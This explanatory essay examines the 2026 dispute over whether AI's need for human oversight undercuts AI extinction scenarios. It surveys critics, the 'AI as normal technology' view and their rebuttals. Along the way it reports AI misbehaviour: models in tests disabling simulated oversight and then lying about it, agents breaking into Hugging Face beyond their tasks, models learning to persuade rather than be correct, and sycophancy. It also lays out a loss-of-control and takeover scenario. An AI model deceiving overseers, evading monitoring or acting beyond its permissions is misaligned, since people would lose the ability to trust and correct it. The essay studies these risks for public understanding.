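# Whether current AI systems need human oversight, and what that implies about AI extinction scenarios

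## What the dispute is about

AI systems in 2026 write software, solve hard mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on computers, but people still set most of those tasks, look over the results and run the data centres. Researchers, company staff and commentators disagree about what this reliance on people implies about whether AI could one day cause human extinction. Some critics dismiss the danger because a machine that does nothing without people seems unlikely to wipe them out. Others expect AI to need less and less help but think that people will keep control of it anyway. A third group thinks that the need for help is temporary and that people may lose control of AI when it no longer needs them.

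The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

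Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his post, in which he gave AI a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

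Coxon described what other people believe could happen by about 2030, whereas Hubinger gave his own probability, with a deadline of about 2036. Neither said that extinction was more likely than not, or that the models then on sale could cause it. Coxon was warning about future systems that he expected soon. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quoted his description of them as "superhuman systems that can hack anything". His complaint about the companies' safety work, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was that it is inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not that it is a sham.

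Critics answered within days. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, while granting that Coxon was well placed to say what people inside the companies think. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. The columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) addressed oversight most directly, writing in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, "Nothing AI does happens entirely on its own."

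Some critics also suspected marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out that Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Marketing is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who left the company two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is harder to rule out for Hubinger, who still works there. But people's motives don't determine whether their claims are true, so the rest of the dispute doesn't depend on settling them.

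### Two meanings of "need oversight"

"AI needs human oversight" can mean that a system will fail at its task without human help, or that it may do harm unless people watch it. People on both sides of the September exchange could accept the sentence and draw opposite conclusions from it.

A pan of oil left on a lit stove will reach frying temperature without a cook, then keep heating until it catches fire. It needs supervision to be safe, but not to heat up. In one sense the oil does nothing by itself, since someone lit the burner and a gas company supplies the fuel, but that dependence on people doesn't help anyone once the kitchen is on fire.

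An AI system could finish a long job unattended but, along the way, delete files its user wanted or access a computer without permission. By contrast, a chatbot that loses track of what it is doing halfway through a week-long project needs a lot of help, but if left alone it usually just does bad work.

*Dependence* here means the extent to which a system cannot reach a result, or keep running, without people. It offers some protection, because a system that cannot complete a long plan without help cannot complete a long harmful plan without help either. But companies are working hard to remove that dependence, since a product that needs less help is worth more, and the protection will last only as long as the dependence does. A system that is unsafe without supervision offers no such protection, because it may need oversight that nobody is providing.

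*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight" in two senses, even though it was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The chapter on jobs says that current systems "require human oversight for complex tasks", meaning that their work will not be good enough without it. In the chapter on loss of control, oversight means the monitoring that a future system might evade. The report also describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An *agent* takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

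### What people contribute

"Human involvement" covers several quite different activities, and a system may need one of them and do without the others.

- Someone chooses the goal: which problem to attack, which program to write.
- Someone may suggest the approach, by proposing a method or by steering the system out of a dead end.
- Someone checks the result. How much work this takes varies enormously by field. In a *checkable domain*, such as formal mathematics, a machine can test quickly and reliably whether an answer is right, which leaves people with far less to check.
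- Someone grants access. Bengio and colleagues separate access in the narrow sense, meaning the channels through which a system can affect the world (an internet connection, say), from permissions, meaning its authority to take particular actions, such as running code or starting a payment.
- Someone keeps the hardware running. People make the chips, supply the electricity, replace the broken machines and pay for all of it.

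*Human direction* means choosing the goal, the problem or the approach. *Human oversight* means watching, checking, approving or stopping what a system does. Decisions about access count as oversight, since whoever can grant access can also refuse it. These decisions matter because, as Bengio and colleagues note, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

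Given this list, Hiltzik's sentence is almost certainly true but weaker than it seems. It holds for a system that asks a person to approve every step, but it would also hold for one that took a single line of instruction and then worked unwatched for a month on hardware that people maintain. Safety depends on which kinds of involvement remain and whether any of them lets a person stop the system in time.

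### The extinction scenario

An *extinction scenario* is a sequence of events by which AI leads to the death of all humans. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* sorts the fears into two broad paths, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. People who use AI as a weapon direct it throughout, so it is no reassurance that AI takes its orders from people. Most of the argument about oversight concerns loss of control, and the standard version of that scenario has five steps.

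1. Companies build very capable AI, able to plan and act over long periods without help.
2. That AI takes over the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up sharply. This is *recursive self-improvement*: AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, with people contributing less and less. The process ends in superintelligence.
3. The resulting system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended.
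4. Oversight fails. People do not notice what the system is doing, or they notice and cannot stop it.
5. The system is able to kill everyone, and its aims lead it to do so.

The self-improvement step goes back to a 1965 article by the British mathematician I. J. Good on what he called the ultraintelligent machine. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added the condition that people would have to be able to keep the machine under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the later steps at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that such a system could have almost any final aim, and that many aims would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference. The worry about control is as old as the field,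 and Bengio and colleagues also trace it to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

Misalignment is the step with the most ordinary examples, though it may sound the most fanciful. A system can go wrong because its makers rewarded a poor substitute for what they wanted. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers. The systems got better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither system was dangerous, and neither case shows how a superintelligence would behave, but both show that misalignment doesn't require malice or anything like a mind that turns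 against its makers.

The five steps don't have to occur together. A misaligned system may be too weak to matter, a strong one may be caught, and self-improvement may not be necessary. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to be present for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. It doesn't matter how the capabilities arise. Ordinary research by people could in principle produce them, but more slowly, which would leave more time to notice trouble.

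The scenario could also end in *disempowerment*, humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, with everyone still alive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon's post, distinguished disempowerment from extinction in a statement that Axios quoted. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano expects that they will permanently lose control of it, and in that case "most people could die". Other writers make the distinction less carefully. Some use "doom" for literal extinction, as Axios explains, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society, so two people who quote the same probability of doom may be estimating different things.

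Every step in the argument is an assumption. Some assumptions matter much more than others, because varying them across their plausible range greatly changes the conclusion. Facts about oversight in 2026 could be accurate and still barely change the conclusion if they bear only on assumptions that matter little.

### Where the two sides agree

Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks that the AI of early 2026 could have carried out this scenario. Axios talked with dozens of people inside the companies and reported that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026 and based on evidence from before December 2025, gives the fullest statement of this common ground. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It found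 that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control.

AI agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new machines, such as passing the identity checks that cloud computing companies require. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. But models that behaved in such ways typically failed at something basic, or the researchers caught them. A real loss of control would require models to combine several of these abilities over a long period outside the laboratory.

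This finding applies to particular systems at a particular time, and it goes out of date quickly. According to the Safety Report, the length of task that agents can complete by themselves had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2026, the evidence for the finding will be at least a year old, and it was reassuring largely because agents could not yet complete long tasks by themselves.

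Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, announced its assessment of the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

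That sounds like a reversal of the February finding, but much of the difference comes from how loss of control is defined. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as humans being unable to *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This is a far lower bar than the Safety Report's, which is control that nobody can regain. The Hugging Face intrusion falls well short of that higher bar because people stopped it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. The common ground on catastrophe therefore remains, while there is less secure agreement on the more modest claim that people can reliably keep today's agents within bounds.

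The remaining dispute is mostly about the future. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. They judged the evidence insufficient to say whether or how present capabilities and tendencies would scale up into a loss of control. Two people can therefore agree on how much help a system needs today but disagree about whether that need is a lasting limit of the technology or will disappear with next year's models.

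## The case that today's systems depend on people

The critics make their points in separate columns, blog posts and papers, but together they form an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. People supply the goals and the judgment behind what AI systems do.
2. No system has improved itself in a sustained way without people.
3. When AI solves a hard problem under human direction, that is evidence of skill, not of independence.
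4. So it is implausible that AI will cause human extinction in the near term.

The argument is strongest against loss-of-control scenarios, because a system that depends on people would struggle to carry out a long plan against their wishes. If it also cannot improve itself, it will stay roughly as capable as its makers built it, which gives them time to find out what it does.

### Who is behind the results

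Hiltzik states the first premise in its broadest form, writing that everything people attribute to an AI system "boils down at some level to human activity". He supports this with two disputes about credit. In the first, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician working on the same problem, whose team may have used an OpenAI system as a tool, essentially accused the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied it but could not rule out that de-identified data from the team's use had helped improve its models. In the second, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had already found the pattern and had revealed it to Claude while using it. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work and had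 not trained Claude on users' transcripts.

If both complaints are right, they would show that the models learned from people, which is different from needing people now. Every mathematician learned from others, and a system that has absorbed a team's ideas may be able to use them later without help. The disputes are better evidence about who deserves the credit than about what the systems could do alone.

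Hiltzik also applies the premise to the Hugging Face intrusion, as does Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Hiltzik quotes her objecting to the picture of "rogue agents who escape from their cages" and blaming the people who failed to engineer safe testing conditions. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) gives her reasons in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The engineers had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention, so on this account the system needed human oversight and did not get it.

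Mitchell makes a broader complaint about metaphor in her review of a book by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. She contrasts thinking of language models as intelligent agents with thinking of them as "cultural technologies" of the same broad kind as libraries. She points out that it would be strange to claim that the Library of Congress "knows" more than any human alive. If language models belong with libraries, then much of the fear of scheming machines comes from the verbs people use to describe them. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, extends the point to policy, arguing that mythological language misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking. Sinha finds the same broken metaphors in the panic over rogue minds and in the utopian hype, and cites Donald Trump's proposal to the UN General Assembly in September to rename frontier AI "super intelligence".

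Goedecke (2026) gives a practical reply in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, arguing that treating agents as human-like is a better way to predict what they will do. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, the research nonprofit METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attacks on Hugging Face. Goedecke notes that they formed a hierarchy of planners and executors, that some accepted being sacrificed for the group, and that others argued or refused to cooperate. Expecting human-like behaviour explains all of this, without the separate explanations needed if the agents are thought of as ordinary programs. Goedecke is not claiming that agents have feelings, just as people who say that Amazon "wants" something don't mean that the company has an inner life.

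Mitchell seems right about responsibility, and that words like "rogue" suggest more about AI systems' minds than anyone has shown. But her comparison with libraries doesn't help much with the question of danger, because AI systems, unlike libraries, can break into other systems.

### El Louadi's test of the record

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis gives the most systematic defence of the second premise, that no system has kept improving itself without people. His *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) responds to two publications from the same year, the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that both depend on a chain of reasoning, developed from Good to Bostrom, that runs from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence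 to lethal misalignment. He examines each step and concludes that none was observed between 2023 and 2025.

El Louadi offers the most evidence on the intelligence explosion. He reports that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, stopped improving after two to four additional reasoning steps. People also devised every major design advance of the period, including mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each input) and methods for handling long documents. Even when researchers let models compete against themselves or evolve, people decided what the search could vary and what counted as success. These are the paper's best observations. Its most sweeping claim, that the self-improvement hypothesis "appears irrelevant under current training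 regimes", is weaker support because El Louadi quotes it from a 2025 review by McKenzie and colleagues that is missing from the paper's reference list, so readers cannot easily check it.

Two graphs are meant to show that people are still paying for all the progress. One plots loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors, from 2012 to 2025, and the line falls smoothly with no sudden drop. But El Louadi did not plot measured losses. He took the growth in computing power used for training and converted it into *predicted* losses with a scaling law, a formula in which loss L falls as a power of computing power C:

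L = k × C^(−α)

If C grows exponentially at a rate g, then log L = constant − αgt, where t is time. This is a straight line on the kind of graph he uses, regardless of what real systems were doing in those years. The line could bend only if the growth of computing power changed. A burst of self-improvement that got more out of the same computers would not show up in the line, so its smoothness is not evidence that no such burst happened.

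The other graph shows annual research and development spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion by 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi interprets this as diminishing returns, whereas an intelligence explosion should make each improvement cheaper. But MMLU scores stop at 100, so a model that already gets 90% of the questions right cannot gain 16 points, however much better it becomes. Rising spending is also ambiguous, since companies spend more when they expect each dollar to buy more.

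El Louadi then argues that sixty years without an explosion demand a "Bayesian update toward skepticism". Bayes' rule gives the size of that update. It multiplies the odds that Good was right by a ratio, which is the probability of seeing no explosion by 2025 if he was right, divided by the probability of seeing none if he was wrong. The second probability is 1. The first depends on how likely it was that by 2025 someone would have built the machine Good had in mind, one that designs machines better than people can. El Louadi maintains that nobody had built it by then. If nobody was ever likely to, the ratio is close to 1 and the sixty years are only weak evidence against Good. Someone who had given the machine a 30% chance of arriving by 2025, and who expected an explosion soon after, would use a ratio of 0.7. If they started out 50% confident in Good, they would end up at about 41%, a modest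 update toward scepticism.

He anticipates the reply that AI has not yet reached the critical threshold, and answers that scaling laws show smooth progress with no sign of one. But we would expect smooth progress so far whether or not there is a threshold ahead, just as a pan of oil on the stove heats steadily until it catches fire.

On misalignment, El Louadi lists the known faults of current models, such as inventing facts, repeating biases and flattering users, and classes them all as ordinary engineering problems. He finds the flattery especially revealing because it shows too much deference to people rather than a cold pursuit of power. This is a fair point against the more dramatic depictions of AI, but a model that tells users what they want to hear, when its makers wanted the truth, is misaligned in a mild and literal sense. El Louadi also writes that measured rates of catastrophic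 failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but he cites no measurements.

The paper carries the date 30 November 2025, and the year since then has treated its findings unevenly.

- *No autonomous agency.* This has aged worst. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated a long series of actions that their makers had not asked for. They may still have lacked the "autonomous strategic awareness" El Louadi was looking for, but his general denial of agency no longer fits the record.
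- *Serious researchers have moved on.* El Louadi took the disappearance of the word "ultraintelligence" from technical writing as a sign of growing consensus against runaway AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has since put his name to a paper on the intelligence explosion. Its other authors, according to Gioino (2026), in *We can’t trust them completely*, include leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.
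- *Models are narrow.* This is harder to maintain now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Marcus thinks that the proof owed much to tools peculiar to mathematics.
- *No sustained self-improvement without people.* This has held up. Even Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote of AI getting better at making AI as something the new methods should extend to, and did not claim that it was already under way.

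So the second premise has held in the past, and it is the finding that matters most to the critics' argument. El Louadi offers much weaker evidence that it will continue to hold.

### Skill without independence

Marcus stated the third premise most clearly in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), two days after the proof was announced. He argues that current AI could not have found the proof on its own, because it took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. If artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) had arrived, he argues, it would not have needed that guidance. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, an amazing feat that didn't carry over to much else.

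In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) gives a reason to expect such gaps. We can often guess from one of a person's skills what else they will be good at, but this doesn't work with AI, because a model may do excellently on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who argued that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that there is no easy fix. If that is right, a model's proof of a famous theorem is little evidence that it could run a laboratory, let alone take over the world.

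The premise that skill and independence are different is correct, and people who treated the proof as evidence that AI no longer needs anyone were mistaken. But needing help with one of the hardest problems in mathematics doesn't imply needing help with easier work. Mathematicians working without AI had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and that doesn't show that they can't work independently.

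If AI's abilities are so jagged that success at one task is a poor guide to success at the next, then failure is a poor guide too. Someone who discounts AI's impressive results for this reason can't treat its embarrassing ones as a reliable measure of what it can do. A model that can't manage a small business might still be very good at finding holes in computer security.

### Whose word counts

Much of the public alarm in September came from the standing of the people raising it. Ball and the linguist Emily Bender challenge that standing. If they are right, the other side has less evidence against the critics' premises.

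Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he complains that journalists never asked how Hubinger had arrived at a figure above 10%, which to Ball seems "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face incident, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all. Ball thinks working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. His later essay *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes a myth of geniuses whose inventions no one else can understand. He thinks the industry has cultivated this myth and now seems to believe it. He quotes Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Marcus makes a narrower complaint, that people at these companies know their technology but have no special knowledge of how the wider world or wars work.

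Ball is right to ask where the 10% came from. A probability given without a method shouldn't change anyone's mind much. But "implausible" is also a judgment about probability, and the critics don't derive theirs from a model either. Discrediting the 10% figure is not evidence that the true probability is low.

Marcus's distinction shows where insiders have an advantage. Knowing how to train a language model qualifies someone to judge how quickly models are improving and how much of the work at the companies still needs people, though not whether humanity could survive a war with machines. Insiders have also seen unreleased systems that outsiders haven't. The critics' conclusion depends on how fast models are improving and how much they still need people.

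### Whether the conclusion follows

Premises 1 to 3 describe what has happened so far, so how well they support a conclusion about the future depends on how far ahead that conclusion extends.

The argument is nearly valid if its conclusion covers only the AI that exists now. It still needs the premise that nobody will give these systems the help they lack. That premise is doubtful for misuse, because a group trying to use AI as a weapon would willingly supply goals and judgment, and Hiltzik himself tells readers to worry about the humans and not the machines. The premise is easy to accept for loss of control. This version of the argument is probably correct, but it doesn't contradict Coxon or Hubinger, who were warning about systems that nobody has built yet.

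To answer a warning about 2030 or 2036, the critics need a premise about the rate of change, roughly that AI's dependence on people will not shrink enough by then to make a catastrophic loss of control possible. Premises 1 to 3 do not imply this.

A rough calculation shows how much the length of this dependence varies with the pace of progress. Suppose that a system can do, unaided, tasks that take a person eight hours, and that a takeover would require tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 250 times as long, or about eight doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the pace that the *International AI Safety Report* gave for the years since 2019, the gap would close in less than five years. At one doubling every two years, it would take sixteen. The one-year threshold is invented, and task length is only one aspect of dependence. Still, the critics' three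 premises would be equally true today at either pace, and at the faster one the gap would close well within Hubinger's decade.

El Louadi's graphs were meant to support the critics' view that progress is slow, but they don't. Sutskever's remark about generalisation is better evidence, since a fundamental weakness with no easy fix could keep people in the loop for a long time. Marcus's observation that mathematics has tools for checking answers that most fields lack is also better evidence. Both give reasons to expect uneven progress, but neither includes an estimate of when systems will stop needing people.

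Recent experience is a reason not to be confident that current limits will last. Joseph Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (*Scientific American*, 12 August 2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Alpöge and Claude had a proof by 20 November. A week before that, according to the Yudkowsky post that Mowshowitz quotes, forecasters still expected one in 2035. This is a single case, and people remember it because it was a surprise. Forecasts also miss in the other direction; in 2023 an OpenAI engineer was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. These misses support wide uncertainty about the rate of progress, which isn't enough to call extinction by 2036 either implausible or likely.

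El Louadi's own table is less reassuring than his prose. It lists the misalignment of a superintelligence as speculative, with no observed effects, and puts it "5-10+ years" away. Five years from late 2025 is around the end of the decade, well inside Hubinger's window. He also concedes that data up to 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration. Carlos Orsi (2026), who doesn't take the extinction talk very seriously, observes in *So, what's the beef with AI?* that people who dismiss doomsday predictions will be wrong exactly once, and he calls relying on a clean record the "so far so good fallacy".

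**AI in principle.** The most ambitious version of the argument is that AI will always depend on people. This requires a premise about the nature of the technology, and the critics offer three.

Hiltzik claims that everything AI does comes down "at some level" to human activity. If "at some level" is read loosely enough that the claim will always be true, it would be true even of an AI that had killed everyone, so it can't be a reason to think that no AI will do so.

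El Louadi also observes that people choose the objective a model trains on, and they may well continue to do so. However, the standard account of misalignment already assumes that people choose the objective, as they did for the coin-collecting agent.

Finally, Bender (2026) rejects the concept itself, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for a funding proposal in the 1950s, and people have since applied it to chess programs, protein models, translation software and chatbots, which are separate, purpose-built systems. Putting them under one name, she argues, creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. Bender accepts that a system can work on data it wasn't developed with, and that one type of algorithm can serve many tasks. But she calls the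 pursuit of an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do far more problematic. She writes that researchers have treated huge datasets and long lists of test tasks as proxies for such generality without good grounds.

Bender's history is a good reason to distrust general claims about what "AI" will do, but it is a weaker objection to claims about particular systems. Anthropic has used Claude both to look for enzymes and to prove theorems, so "purpose-built" doesn't describe it well. The extinction scenario requires systems that can break into computers, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and people can test for each of those abilities without defining intelligence.

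### Where the critics disagree

The critics reach a similar conclusion about the near term but differ widely in how they see AI. Marcus writes that machines are not yet superintelligent but presumably will be eventually, so he cannot think their dependence on people is permanent. His main reason for dismissing extinction is that he doubts a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. He has held a middle position for years. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that he signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the later one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he advises against either panicking over Yudkowsky and Soares's book or dismissing it.

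Marcus is alarmed about present AI and has been criticized for it. In October he posted a warning that AI agents were attacking American banks, and Lawson (2026) used the post in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* as a case study in how writers blur fact and fiction to raise fear. Ball and El Louadi want governments to act urgently on other problems. Ball lists fraud, the generation of child sexual abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes that subvert democracy, while El Louadi is mainly worried about lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

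These differences affect what would change each critic's mind. If an AI system carried out a year of research without help and improved its successor in the process, Marcus could no longer use his argument from the Riemann proof and would have to rely on his doubts about how a superintelligence could kill everyone. The result would also provide much of the "concrete, replicable evidence" that El Louadi says he is waiting for. Bender could accept the result and still object to the name.

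## The case that people will keep control as AI improves

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect people to stay in charge of AI even when it no longer needs much help. Coxon's critics mostly pointed to what AI cannot do without people. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case instead on institutions, legal liability and how slowly organisations adopt new tools, so an AI that helps prove a famous theorem does little to weaken it.

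Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that acts for itself. They describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend that people treat it as one. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Someone could accept their median and still agree with Hubinger that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst tenth of outcomes are.

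### Why adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which its use spreads. The legal scholarship review site Jotwell gives an example from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means convincing large numbers of law firms to use the tool. The large effects on society come only at the end, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every stage has its own speed limit.

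Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow innovation is the self-driving car. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better cars collected better data and that data improved the cars further, but the process took more than two decades because every round put people on real roads at risk. They expect similarly slow progress wherever mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the task well. Knowledge that requires experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy, comes even more slowly.

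Organisations can also be slow to adopt a product that already exists. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the software used decades-old statistical techniques. The two attribute much of the lag to safety, since the failures of complex models are hard to foresee. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

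Even successful tools may displace few people. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models but employs 55% more radiologists than it once did, according to Prospect magazine. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for the World Bank, Narayanan also cites the electrification of factories. Owners saw modest gains from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and workers around them, which took decades.

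Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim is that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, when people put AI to use, rather than from development. If so, recursive self-improvement inside a company would do little harm until someone released the results, and society would have time to react. The Hugging Face intrusion is a problem for this claim because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in.

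### Intelligence, power and the work of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They argue that intelligence is not a single scale on which species can be ranked, and that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, matters more for AI's effects than intelligence does. People have been gaining power through technology for thousands of years without their brains changing much, so in their view AI should be compared with people who have AI and every other tool at their disposal. On this view, a brilliant system with no money, network access or authority to act isn't very powerful.

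The distinction is a good one, but it offers less protection than it seems to. A system can be powerful because people gave it access, or it can be clever enough to get access that nobody gave it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI will leave people far behind in relatively few real-world mental tasks, because many outcomes depend on chance and people already perform near the limit of what is possible. They propose testing this with two predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it will not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The second prediction could hold even if AI became much better than people at changing minds in general.

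"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. People can do this without approving every action. They can audit a system before and during its use, monitor it and step in when it behaves unexpectedly, or give it only the access its task requires, a security principle called *least privilege*.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how normal such a world would be. It interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. When machines replaced muscle power, people could move to mental work, and the post asks what they will do when machines take over that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will supervise the machines. But supervising them gives people control only if they can tell a bad decision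 from a good one in time to reverse it.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's theses in its reply, *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*. Most of the disagreement comes from the group's forecast that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that this will make it so capable that current judgments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

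Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay to state a worldview, not to answer every counter-argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They were also surprised that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because they think one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. This is consistent with their theory, which is about institutions and depends little on how well any one model performs.

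**Slow diffusion.** The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis predictor, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned about such figures in their essay, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both sets of figures could be right, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion counts as a user but still decides on the treatment.

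*AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but not that this makes it a normal technology. The AI Futures Project argues that slow adoption in places like hospitals doesn't rule out its scenario, which needs fast adoption only by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated and know the tools better than anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and it needs separate treatment.

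**Speed limits.** The group thinks self-driving cars have taken so long to develop because AI learns inefficiently from data, whereas teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It sees no reason for that inefficiency to last. But a reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles made the good point in the comments that learners take corners with a counterintuitive movement nobody has taught them, so they may be drawing on abilities that evolved over a very long time. Engineers might find those abilities harder to reproduce.

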